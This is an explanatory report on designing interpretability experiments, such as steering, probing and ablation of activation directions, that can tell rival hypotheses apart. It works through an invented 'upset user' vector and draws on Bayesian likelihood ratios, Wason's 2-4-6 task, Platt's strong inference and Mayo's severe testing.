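# Designing experiments that discriminate between rival hypotheses about a model's internals, and the baselines they need

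## Experiments on a model's internals and the claims they are used to support

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining and altering the numbers inside it. Researchers make claims such as "this pattern of numbers represents refusal" or "these components do the addition". It is often easy to run an experiment that supports such a claim, but the result usually fits other explanations too. An effect can also look impressive only because nobody tried the same procedure with an arbitrary pattern. Much of the skill is therefore in choosing experiments whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct, and in choosing a baseline, which is the result of the same procedure with the thing under test replaced.

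### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96), and computes a score for every token that could come next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input. Weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input.

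Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the layers of a transformer pass information to one another by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the result as a residual stream: a running vector at each token position, equal to the token's initial list of numbers plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the answer back in. If $x^l$ is the stream on arrival at layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

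$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l) + \text{MLP}\big(x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l)\big).$$

The attention block (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward block (MLP) works on each position separately. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer writes there stays until a later layer removes it. This makes the stream a convenient place both to look for information and to intervene, since later layers receive what earlier ones computed only through it.

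### What it means for a concept to be a direction

Elhage and colleagues argue that the individual coordinates of the stream have no special standing, because one could rotate the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. This is a reason not to expect a single coordinate to represent a concept. Single neurons inside the feed-forward blocks are more promising, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others.

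A direction is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the activations at a layer. Saying that a concept "is" a direction $v$ can mean that the dot product of the activation with $v$ (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is high when the text involves the concept and low otherwise. It can also mean that adding $v$ to the activation makes the model behave as though the concept were present. Researchers often find that both are true of the same vector, but neither implies the other.

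The case against using neurons as units of analysis is weaker than it used to be. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the learned dictionaries built to replace them. Their result concerns neurons within the blocks, so it does not affect the argument about rotating the residual stream, and most claims about concepts are still about directions.

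### Making a vector by difference of means

The commonest recipe for a direction is also the simplest. Collect texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, run the model on both, average the activations at one layer over each set, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} h(p),$$

where $h(p)$ is the activation on text $p$, $D_+$ is the set with the concept and $D_-$ the set without it.

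In an invented example used throughout, a researcher collects a few hundred messages from users who are plainly upset and a few hundred from users who are not. She records the residual stream at the last token before the model's reply begins, then subtracts the mean activation for the other messages from the mean for the upset ones to get a vector $v$. Suppose, for simplicity, that the stream has three dimensions, and that the mean is (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for the upset messages and (0.5, 0.5, 2.0) for the others. Then $v$ is (1.5, 0, −1.0). A new message with activation (1.8, 0.3, 1.1) has a dot product with $v$ of 1.6, and another with activation (0.6, 0.4, 1.9) has one of −1.0. If the first writer is upset and the second calm, and further messages follow the same pattern, $v$ separates the two kinds of message. The researcher then adds $v$ to the activations while the model answers ordinary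 messages, and the replies are gentler. She concludes that $v$ represents "the user is upset".

The choice of $D_-$ matters as much as the choice of $D_+$. When no matched texts exist, a common fallback is to subtract the average over the whole dataset, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. For each of eight emotions, *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) instead subtracts the average of the other seven. This removes whatever all the emotions have in common, so the resulting sadness vector distinguishes sad text from angry or joyful text but may not distinguish it from emotionally neutral text, such as a tax form.

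The closest real counterpart to the upset-user vector comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a named emotion, with 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the fiftieth token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across emotions. The resulting vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the team found the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral transcripts and removed those directions from every vector.

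### Reading experiments

Reading experiments look for information in a model's activations without changing the model. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from those activations. In the running example, she could train one to output "upset" or "not upset" and then check its accuracy on messages that were not used to train it. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted, but Zhang and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses it.

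An easier check is to run the model over a large body of text and look at a direction's top-activating examples, the passages whose activations have the highest dot products with it. If the top passages for $v$ are complaints and cries for help, that supports the label. If they are all in lower case with no punctuation, that suggests a different label. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for their emotion vectors and found that the top passages fitted each vector's emotion.

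In another of their experiments, the two methods gave conflicting results. They trained a probe to pick one of 15 emotions from dialogues, looking for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion, whether or not the speaker shows it. The probe was right on 39% to 83% of held-out examples, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But the passages from natural documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the team suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The held-out examples came from the same generated dialogues, so they shared the quirks and could not have exposed the problem.

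Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need someone to name the concept beforehand. It is a second network, which researchers train to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, typically with 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has dimensions. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many entries at once. The entries are the SAE's features, and researchers label them afterwards. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a feature that is labelled "food" because its direction raises the scores of the tokens "Food" and "food". The researcher with the upset users could look for features that are active on their messages and rarely active elsewhere. The reconstruction is never perfect, so the features miss some of what the activation contains.

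### Writing experiments

Writing experiments change the activations and watch what happens to the output. Steering means adding a vector while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the three-dimensional toy, steering the calm message at strength 1 moves its activation from (0.6, 0.4, 1.9) to (2.1, 0.4, 0.9), and its dot product with $v$ rises from −1.0 to 2.25, higher than that of the message from the upset user. Steering can easily push an activation past anything that ordinary text produces.

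In an ablation, the researcher removes part of the model's computation, either by setting a component's activation to zero or to its average value, or by subtracting the part of the residual stream that lies along $v$. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment on "Chinese-specific neurons", which are active mainly on Chinese text. Setting these neurons to zero suppressed the model's ability to write Chinese, and it answered in English even when the prompt called for Chinese. A matching experiment for $v$ would test whether removing it makes replies to people who really are upset less gentle.

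Patching replaces activations from one input with those from another. In the best-known example, which Zhang and colleagues retell, a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The experimenters add random noise to the tokens that name the building, which lowers the probability of "Seattle". They then copy single activations from the undisturbed run into the disturbed one, one layer and one token position at a time. If copying an activation makes "Seattle" likely again, that activation carried the information. The result depends on the choice of the two inputs and on the measure of success, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns. For example, if an upset message and a calm one also differ in length and topic, patching between them transfers those differences too.

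### Three rivals to "the user is upset"

The researcher found that $v$ separates upset from calm messages and that adding $v$ makes replies gentler. At least three other explanations fit the second result, and all are consistent with the first.

1. Any push of that size changes replies. The later layers receive activations unlike those they met in training, and the model falls back on soft, cautious text. The particular direction hardly matters.
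2. The vector stands for a property that goes along with being upset, such as informal wording. The model answers casual messages more warmly, whatever the writer's mood.
3. The vector directly promotes a few gentle words. It raises the scores of tokens such as "sorry" and "gently" at the output, and nothing in the model has registered anything about the user.

The rest of this report is about how to tell these explanations apart. Published work gives reasons to take each of the three seriously.

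Steering with emotion vectors can have unintended side effects. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered along an axis from anger to joy. Three blinded raters agreed that the tone had shifted as intended, but the angry text degenerated into garbled profanity while the joyful text stayed fluent. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering a Qwen model with emotion vectors made it produce Chinese tokens. Because of such side effects, experimenters compare a vector with random directions of the same length. Even without that comparison, opposite effects from two vectors suggest that their directions matter, because a generic disturbance would be unlikely to produce them. Sofroniew and colleagues asked their model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the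 scores used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, while the "hostile" vector, at the same strength, lowered it by 303.

The second rival hypothesis follows almost directly from the method. A difference of means contains every average difference between the two sets of texts, including unwanted ones. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task as common confounds. People who are upset, for example, may well write shorter sentences and swear more. Sofroniew and colleagues thought some such confounds likely remained in their vectors even after cleaning.

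Their paper also points to a correlated property that is easy to miss, the emotional tone of the coming reply. In prompts where the user's feelings and a suitable reply should differ, the emotion readings at the end of the user's message were almost uncorrelated with those at the last token before the reply (a correlation of 0.11). The readings at that last token predicted the reply's emotional tone well (a correlation of 0.87). The invented researcher took her activations at that token, so her vector may represent "a kind reply comes next" rather than anything about the user. Such a vector would still separate upset from calm messages and make replies gentler.

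Any vector $v$ added to the residual stream can promote particular words. Because layers add to the stream, part of $v$ can travel straight to the end, where the model multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix to get the token scores. Multiplying $v$ by that matrix shows which tokens it promotes, a technique called the logit lens. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their "sad" vector promotes "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and that "desperate" promotes "urgent" and "bankrupt". So real emotion vectors do promote emotional words, but how much of their effect on behaviour comes from this remains an open question. The same team varied only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol, from safe to dangerous, and the emotion readings changed although the wording barely did. This is good evidence that the vectors respond to more than vocabulary, but weaker evidence about what they do when added, because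 a vector can respond to meaning and still act mainly by promoting words.

In one recent experiment, steering vectors had effects close to those described by the second and third rivals. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built difference-of-means vectors, such as one pointing from taboo to expected, from multiple-choice questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Steering four open models with these vectors moved the answers as intended, by 4.63 on a log-probability scale after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. But with fixed letters, a push towards "expected" can't be distinguished from a push towards "C". The team therefore kept the vectors and reassigned the letters, making A expected, B taboo and C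 normal. The push towards the old letters was still 3.00, while the push towards the intended meanings was −0.33, slightly the wrong way. Most of the letter effect came from a small part of each vector, about 15% of its squared length, that lay along directions to which the answer letters' scores are especially sensitive.

On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday moral judgements, Gao and colleagues found by contrast that the effect of the same method followed the meaning more than the letter. The choice of layer may explain some of the difference. They steered at middle layers on Social Chemistry 101 but about three-quarters of the way up the model on NormBank, where the old letters influenced the results mainly at the later depths they tried. With the original lettering, a vector that carries the meaning and one that carries the letter would have scored the same.

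## When a result favours one hypothesis over another

The researcher with the upset-user vector $v$ has two results that fit her explanation. How much they support it depends on how well they fit the alternatives, and Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact. For a hypothesis $H$, a rival $R$ and a result $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)} \;=\; \frac{P(H)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid R)}.$$

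The left-hand side is the posterior odds, or how many times more probable $H$ is than $R$ after the experiment. The prior odds, $P(H)/P(R)$, are the same comparison before the experiment. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under $H$ divided by its probability under $R$. The experiment affects the odds only through this ratio, so if the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, however striking the result looks.

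### A weak test and a strong one

Suppose the researcher initially thinks it equally likely that $v$ represents "the user is upset" and that it represents informal wording. She collects a new batch of messages from upset and calm users, and $v$ separates the two groups. Allowing for noise, this result had a probability of about 0.9 if $v$ represents being upset, and about 0.8 if it represents informal wording, because upset people tend to write informally. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises the probability that $v$ represents being upset from 50% to 53%. Ten independent results of this kind would have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2, and would raise it from 50% to 76%.

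Now suppose she finds formal letters from upset people and slangy notes from cheerful ones. If $v$ represents being upset, the probability that its readings will be higher on the letters is again 0.9. If it represents informal wording, its readings should be higher on the notes, and the probability that they will be higher on the letters is perhaps 0.05. Higher readings on the letters would then have a likelihood ratio of 18, enough to raise her confidence that $v$ represents being upset from 50% to 95%. She would need 25 of the weaker results to have the same effect.

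The same probabilities determine how strongly a failure would count against her hypothesis. If the letters do not get the higher readings, the ratio is 0.1/0.95, and the odds become more than nine to one in favour of informal wording. If $v$ had failed to separate the new batch of ordinary messages, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.2, which only halves the odds. Failure with the letters would be much stronger evidence against her hypothesis, which is why success with them is stronger evidence for it. To compare experiments this way before running them, she can calculate expected information gain, which also takes into account how likely each outcome is.

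Nobody knows these probabilities to two decimal places, but the comparison tolerates some error. If the letters result had a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.05 under the informal-wording explanation, the ratio would still be 6, more than that of all ten weak results combined. A result can also favour $H$ even if it is improbable under $H$. For example, a result with a probability of 0.1 under $H$ and 0.01 under $R$ favours $H$ ten to one. The usual mistake is to think about the probability under $H$ and never estimate the probability under $R$.

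### Why ten confirmations are rarely worth ten

Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. In general, for two results,

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid R)} \;=\; \frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid R)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid R,E_1)},$$

so the second factor depends on how probable the second result is for someone who already knows the first. The informal-wording explanation gave the first batch a probability of 0.8, rather than something higher, largely because the researcher was unsure whether the upset people in her sources really do write less formally. Once $v$ has separated the first batch, anyone who holds that explanation will conclude that they do, and will expect a second batch from the same sources to separate as well. Its probability is now perhaps 0.97 under either hypothesis, and its likelihood ratio is 1.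 Ten batches leave her close to 1.125, a long way short of 3.2.

More data of the same kind makes luck a less plausible explanation, but it also repeats the confound. Gao and colleagues could have added a thousand more questions with the original lettering without learning whether their vectors pushed the model towards the meaning or the letter.

The main error is to keep confirming predictions that many explanations share. Researchers can easily mistake this for thoroughness, because each new success is real and the list of successes keeps growing.

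### Wason's 2-4-6 experiment

The best-known demonstration of this error comes from the psychology of reasoning, in Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule, which they had to discover. They wrote down sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and after each set he told them whether it conformed. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them and they continued, for up to 45 minutes.

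The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule and one never announced any. The most common wrong answer was "numbers increasing in intervals of two". A student with that idea would try 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" every time. Each "yes" had a probability of 1 under both the student's rule and the true one, so the likelihood ratio was 1 however many such triples the student tried.

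The students whose first announcement was wrong had tried an average of 3.7 triples before making it, compared with 8 for the six who were right first time. They had also tried a smaller proportion of triples that did not fit the reasons they had given so far. Wason found that the ratio of these triples to fitting ones was 0.24 to 1 among the 22 students who were wrong, and 1.79 to 1 among the six who were right. Fifteen of the 22 had tried only triples that fitted their reasons.

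After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted that rule in 16 of 31 cases. Some students just reworded their rule. One went from "two is added each time" to the middle number being the mean of the other two, then to equal differences between neighbours, then to adding the same number each time. She then tried 1, 4, 9 and found the answer. Her last three wrong rules were nearly the same, and all her tests before 1, 4, 9 used evenly spaced numbers. A researcher can do something similar by renaming a direction "distress", then "emotional need", then "vulnerability", and testing every label on the same messages.

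A "no" can be as uninformative as a "yes". Wason points out that learning that 6, 4, 2 breaks the rule does not eliminate the hypothesis "increasing in intervals of two", which also excludes that triple. To find the error, a student needs a triple on which the hypothesis and the rule disagree, such as 1, 4, 9.

### When it is sound to test expected positives

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that both positive and negative tests can falsify a hypothesis. A positive test examines a case that should have the property if the hypothesis is right, and a negative test examines one that should lack it. Which kind is more likely to falsify the hypothesis depends on how the set of cases it picks out overlaps with the set that really has the property. Wason's result therefore doesn't prove that people ought to use negative tests,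 although psychologists often cite it as proof.

Suppose the two sets are the same size, and each makes up a fraction $p$ of all cases. Then the hypothesised set contains exactly as many wrong inclusions as there are wrong omissions outside it. Write $z^+$ for the chance that a positive test falsifies the hypothesis and $z^-$ for the chance that a negative test does. The wrong inclusions make up a fraction $z^+p$ of all cases and the wrong omissions a fraction $z^-(1-p)$, so

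$$z^+ = z^-\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If the property is rare, positive tests are much better at finding errors. With $p$ = 0.05, a hypothesis that fails 38% of positive tests fails only 2% of negative ones. In Klayman and Ha's example, a hypothesis about who is at risk of AIDS is much easier to test by looking for healthy people in the supposed risk group than by looking for patients among everybody else. They argue that most properties people form hypotheses about are rare, so the habit Wason observed usually works well.

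Positive testing fails completely when the hypothesised set lies wholly inside the true one, because $z^+$ is then zero and no positive test can expose the error. Wason's task has this structure, since every triple that goes up by two is also increasing. Only about a sixth of all triples are increasing, so the property was rare enough for positive testing, but the students' rule covered far fewer triples than the true one. Positive tests are also the poorer choice when the sets are about equal in size and the property is common, with $p$ above one half. When the hypothesised set surrounds the true one, only positive tests can reveal the mistake.

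A test can also fail because of the particular case the tester picks. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments in which people had to find out whether someone was an extrovert. Many asked what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts both accept the premise of that question and answer it similarly, so the answer has a likelihood ratio near 1. A question such as "Are you shy?" would have been better, and people do ask such questions when they are available.

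The same reasoning applies to the upset-user vector if we treat the messages with high readings on $v$ as the true set and the messages from upset users as the hypothesised one. If $v$ responds to any strong emotion, upset messages lie inside the true set, and testing more of them cannot show that the label is too narrow. To find that out, the researcher can test a message from someone who is overjoyed, or she can start from the messages with the highest readings and check whether their writers are upset, as researchers do when they look at top-activating examples. Klayman and Ha count this second approach as the other half of the positive test strategy. The formal letter from an upset person is an ordinary positive test, since her hypothesis predicts a high reading, but it is informative because the informal-wording explanation predicts a low one.

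Klayman and Ha also describe a variant of Wason's task in which people did much better. In 1980, Tweney and colleagues told subjects that every triple was either a "DAX" or a "MED". Increasing triples were DAX, and all others were MED. The subjects used even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and tested each on cases that should fit it. This led them to try triples that nobody with a single hypothesis would have thought of.

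### Keeping several hypotheses in play

The advice to hold more than one hypothesis is much older than these experiments. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that investigators grow attached to an explanation they have thought of, as a parent does to a child. They dwell on the facts that suit it and care less about the rest, and in time it becomes a "ruling theory". Treating the idea as only a working hypothesis gives some protection, but Chamberlin thought that a working hypothesis easily turns into a ruling one. He recommended drawing up every reasonable explanation at the start and developing them all, so that the investigator doesn't favour any one of them.

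Chamberlin's method supplies the rival hypothesis for the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Researchers have to come up with a rival before they can use Bayes' rule to weigh it, and a researcher who has never thought of informal wording as a rival explanation will not look for formal letters to test it. Elliott and Brook (2007), in *Revisiting Chamberlin*, connect the method to a dispute among statisticians over whether to test one null hypothesis or compare several models. Much interpretability work still tests one null hypothesis, that an effect is zero, and rejecting it eliminates only an alternative that few people believed.

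Chamberlin also saw that the explanations on the list may all be partly true. His example was the origin of the Great Lakes. Rivers had cut valleys there before the ice came, glaciers had then scooped them out, and the earth's crust beneath had bent downwards. Each theory had good evidence and an advocate who thought it sufficient. He argued that the real problem was to measure how much each process had contributed. Steering effects can also be mixtures. A vector may carry both the user's mood and informal wording, and also promote a few gentle words. Asking for the odds between "mood" and "wording" would then wrongly assume that only one of them is true. Quantitative hypotheses are better, for instance "most of the effect remains when the wording is held fixed" against "most of it disappears".

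In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt turned Chamberlin's attitude into a procedure. Researchers list the alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes will each, as nearly as possible, exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt believed that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so fast because people in those fields did this every day and in writing. Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner's blackboards in Cambridge had the newest result at the top, then two or three possible explanations, then experiments that could narrow them down. Platt also gives an older example from chemistry, where benzene should form five compounds with two substituted atoms if its bonds alternate but three if they are equivalent, and chemists found three.

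Platt adds that experiments should aim for a result whose likelihood is close to zero under at least one hypothesis. Such a result eliminates that hypothesis unless the prior odds in its favour were extreme. He suggests asking a speaker who presents a theory what experiment could disprove it, and a speaker who presents an experiment what hypothesis it disproves.

He also tells a story, possibly apocryphal, about a chemistry professor who explained why a certain bond was longer in one compound than in another. When a student pointed out that the table listed it as shorter, the professor explained that just as easily. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so a theory that accommodates "longer" and "shorter" equally well can give each only about 0.5. The result in the table would favour a theory that gave "shorter" a probability of 0.95, with a likelihood ratio of almost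 two to one. Similarly, someone who would explain gentler replies as the model comforting an upset user, and brisker replies as the model being efficient with one, learns very little from seeing either.

Experiments on neural networks rarely give results as clean as the count of benzene compounds. A vector can have part of the predicted effect, in three models out of five, at some layers. A likelihood ratio of 6 describes such a result more accurately than "disproved", so Platt's language of excluding hypotheses doesn't fit. His procedure for finding the experiment still works just as well.

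### What severe testing adds

The philosopher Deborah Mayo doubts that a likelihood ratio is enough, even from a good experiment. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The hypothesis must agree with the data, and there must be a high probability that it would not have passed the test so well if it were false. She has two objections to reporting a Bayes factor, another name for the likelihood ratio, as the measure of how well an experiment supports a claim, and both apply to research on model internals.

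A likelihood ratio can mislead when it leaves out how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis or the data. Suppose a researcher steers with $v$ at each of 20 layers and reports the layer at which replies became gentler by some set amount. If a useless vector has a 5% chance of reaching that amount at any one layer, and the layers are independent, its chance of reaching it at one or more layers is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Had she tried only the layer she reported, she might have claimed a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05 = 18, where 0.9 is the chance that a useful vector succeeds at that layer. The ratio for "the best of 20 layers succeeded" cannot exceed 1/0.64, about 1.6, even if a useful vector is certain to succeed.

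A Bayesian can fix this case by including all 20 results in the calculation. A hypothesis constructed to fit the data is harder to deal with. Mayo cites the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always a rival hypothesis under which things had to turn out as they did. That rival has a likelihood of 1, the maximum. Bayesians can fairly reply that its prior probability is tiny, but a paper that reports only the likelihood ratio leaves the prior out. Labels for directions are often constructed to fit the data too. Somebody looks at the 20 passages with the highest readings and thinks of a phrase that covers them. The phrase is bound to fit those passages, so testing it requires new ones.

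The other objection is that the two hypotheses in a ratio may not be the only ones. In an example Mayo borrows from her Bayesian opponents, one hypothesis is that 90% of swans are white, the other is that all swans are black, and a single white swan is observed. The ratio is infinite, since a white swan is impossible if all are black. Yet the observation hardly tests 90% against 30% or 60%. Mayo calls it a fallacy to treat a hypothesis as well supported because it beats one alternative when the two don't cover all the possibilities. She says this is an objection to Bayes factor tests, not to Bayesian inference in general.

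A result can be strong evidence against one rival hypothesis and no evidence against another. Suppose that adding $v$ makes replies gentler and that adding random vectors of the same length does not. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that any vector of that length would have the same effect, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 18. Against the hypothesis that $v$ represents informal wording, the ratio is about 1, because an informal-wording vector would also have more effect than random ones. In Mayo's terms, the claim that $v$ represents "the user is upset" has not passed a severe test, since it would very probably have passed this one even if it were false. To pass severely, it must survive tests that would have detected each serious way it could be wrong. No such test exists for a rival explanation if every result that anyone can currently obtain is equally probable under that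 rival and under the claim.

In her earlier book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Mayo points out that a claim can be probable and yet poorly tested by the data at hand. Many people find it plausible that a language model keeps track of its users' moods, because doing so helps it to predict what they will write. That plausibility belongs in the prior odds. An experiment is no better for agreeing with what readers already believed, although they accept such experiments easily.

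The two schools still disagree in principle, mainly about whether the number of attempts matters once all the data are reported. This disagreement makes little difference to someone planning an experiment on $v$. Under either view, she should list the ways the claim could be false, estimate the chance of the same result under each, and keep count of everything she tries.

### When a prediction fails

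The physicist Pierre Duhem argued at the start of the twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. It tests the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and the set-up, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is wrong. If the researcher steers with $v$ and the replies do not change, $v$ may have nothing to do with upset users, or she may have chosen the wrong layer, built the vector from too few messages, or added it too weakly.

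The likelihood ratio can take account of this. Let $A$ stand for "the set-up is sound", and assume that it is independent of $H$. The probability of the failure $E$ under the hypothesis is then an average over both possibilities:

$$P(E\mid H) = P(A)\,P(E\mid H,A) + \big(1-P(A)\big)\,P(E\mid H,\text{not }A).$$

Suppose that if $H$ is true, the chance of seeing no change ($E$) is 0.1 with a sound set-up and 0.9 with a faulty one, and that if $H$ is false, the chance is 0.9 with either. If the researcher is certain her set-up is sound, seeing no change has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 and cuts the odds on $H$ to a ninth. If she gives the set-up only a 60% chance of being sound, $P(E\mid H)$ rises to 0.42, and the odds fall by only about half.

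By the same numbers, if $H$ is true, there is an 86% chance that a fault in the set-up caused the failure (0.36 out of 0.42). A researcher who is sure of her hypothesis therefore has good reason to suspect the layer. The danger is that she can blame the set-up after every failure. Some of Wason's students kept rewording a rule he had rejected, which reminded him of magical thinking, where a spell's failure is always blamed on the magician's pronunciation.

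The remedy is to treat the fault as another hypothesis and test its predictions. Platt mentions that the alternatives on the Cambridge blackboards included a list headed "What he did wrong", which was tested by experiment like the rest. If the layer was at fault, other vectors built by the same recipe and added at the same layer should fail too. So the researcher could make a vector for something that is known to steer easily, such as replying in French. If that works, her confidence in the set-up might rise from 60% to 95%. $P(E\mid H)$ then falls to 0.14, and the failure of $v$ cuts the odds to less than a sixth of their previous value, which is most of the reduction she would get if she were certain the set-up worked. Success with the French vector would not show that her upset messages really came from upset people. And if she responds to the failure by trying other layers, she again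 faces the problem of the best of 20.

Auxiliary assumptions also matter when a prediction succeeds. If Gao and colleagues had steered only at middle layers on NormBank, they could have missed the influence of the answer letters. The choice of test data is another such assumption. *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, a 2024 University of Washington doctoral thesis, examines how much the results of tests on explanation methods depend on the kind of test set, even when the experimenter knows the right answers in advance.

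### The same complaint in interpretability

Researchers in the field have made these criticisms themselves for some years. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that studies of neural networks relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and too rarely stated falsifiable hypotheses. One of their case studies was selective neurons, which respond strongly to one kind of input, such as images of cats. These neurons are easy to find and illustrate, and many people inferred that networks depend on them.

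Ablation experiments gave mixed evidence on whether selective neurons matter more to a network. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons were no more important to a network's accuracy than neurons with no clear preference. Another team confirmed this when they removed neurons one at a time, but when they removed many together, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial. One text model had a neuron that became well known for tracking whether a review was positive or negative, but removing it barely affected the model's ability to classify sentiment.

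This is Duhem's problem again. If removing a neuron has no effect, the neuron may do nothing useful, or other neurons may do the same job, and the result is likely either way. Leavitt and Morcos add that ablation disables a neuron in a network that learned to work with it, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons. They had tested that by training networks with a penalty on selectivity, and accuracy hardly fell and sometimes rose. This is much better evidence that selectivity was unnecessary in those networks, because redundancy among selective neurons cannot explain it. It doesn't show that neurons are the wrong thing to study in today's language models, and the results of Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons are still worth studying there.

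Leavitt and Morcos finish by improving one hypothesis in stages.

| Their grade | Hypothesis | What is wrong or right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to count against it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons | Some would exist by chance, or for other reasons |
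| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | It names an intervention and a result, but no rival |
| Strong | Removing neurons selective for a feature should lower accuracy on inputs with that feature, in proportion to their selectivity; if networks rely more on directions across many neurons, removing those should do more damage | Two explanations predict different results in the same experiment |

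Falsifiability, their main demand, takes a hypothesis only part of the way up this table. The weak version is falsifiable because a search might not find any selective neurons, but its prediction would very probably come true even if selectivity were unimportant. Only the strong version includes a rival hypothesis with its own prediction, and a likelihood ratio needs a prediction from each hypothesis.

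We can strengthen the claim about upset users in the same stages. The weakest version is "The vector $v$ is central to the model's empathy." An average version is "Removing $v$ will make replies to upset users less gentle." A strong version would be that removing $v$ makes replies to upset users less gentle even when they write formally, and leaves replies to calm users unchanged even when they write in slang. If $v$ represents informal wording, removing it should instead change the replies to slangy messages, whatever the writer's mood.

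## Choosing the experiment that is expected to tell the most

The researcher has to choose among several possible experiments on $v$ before she knows their results. A likelihood ratio describes a single result, so to compare experiments she needs an average over the results each might give. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed such an average for cases where the aim is to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. Statisticians now call it expected information gain.

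### Entropy before, minus average entropy after

Lindley took his measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If the hypotheses $H_1, H_2, \dots$ have probabilities $P(H_i)$, their entropy is

$$\text{Ent}[P(H)] = -\sum_i P(H_i)\log_2 P(H_i).$$

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely ones have 2 bits, and the entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

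$$\text{EIG} = \text{Ent}[P(H)] - \sum_E P(E)\,\text{Ent}[P(H\mid E)].$$

The sum runs over the possible results $E$. For each result, $\text{Ent}[P(H\mid E)]$ is the uncertainty that would remain after updating by Bayes' rule. The weight $P(E)$ is the probability of getting that result before we know which hypothesis is true. It is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their prior probabilities, $P(E)=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)$. The calculation therefore needs only the prior probabilities and the probability of each result under each hypothesis.

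A particular result can leave the researcher less certain than before. If she is 90% sure of a hypothesis and a result brings her down to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, although she has learned something important. Averaged over all possible results, the entropy never rises.

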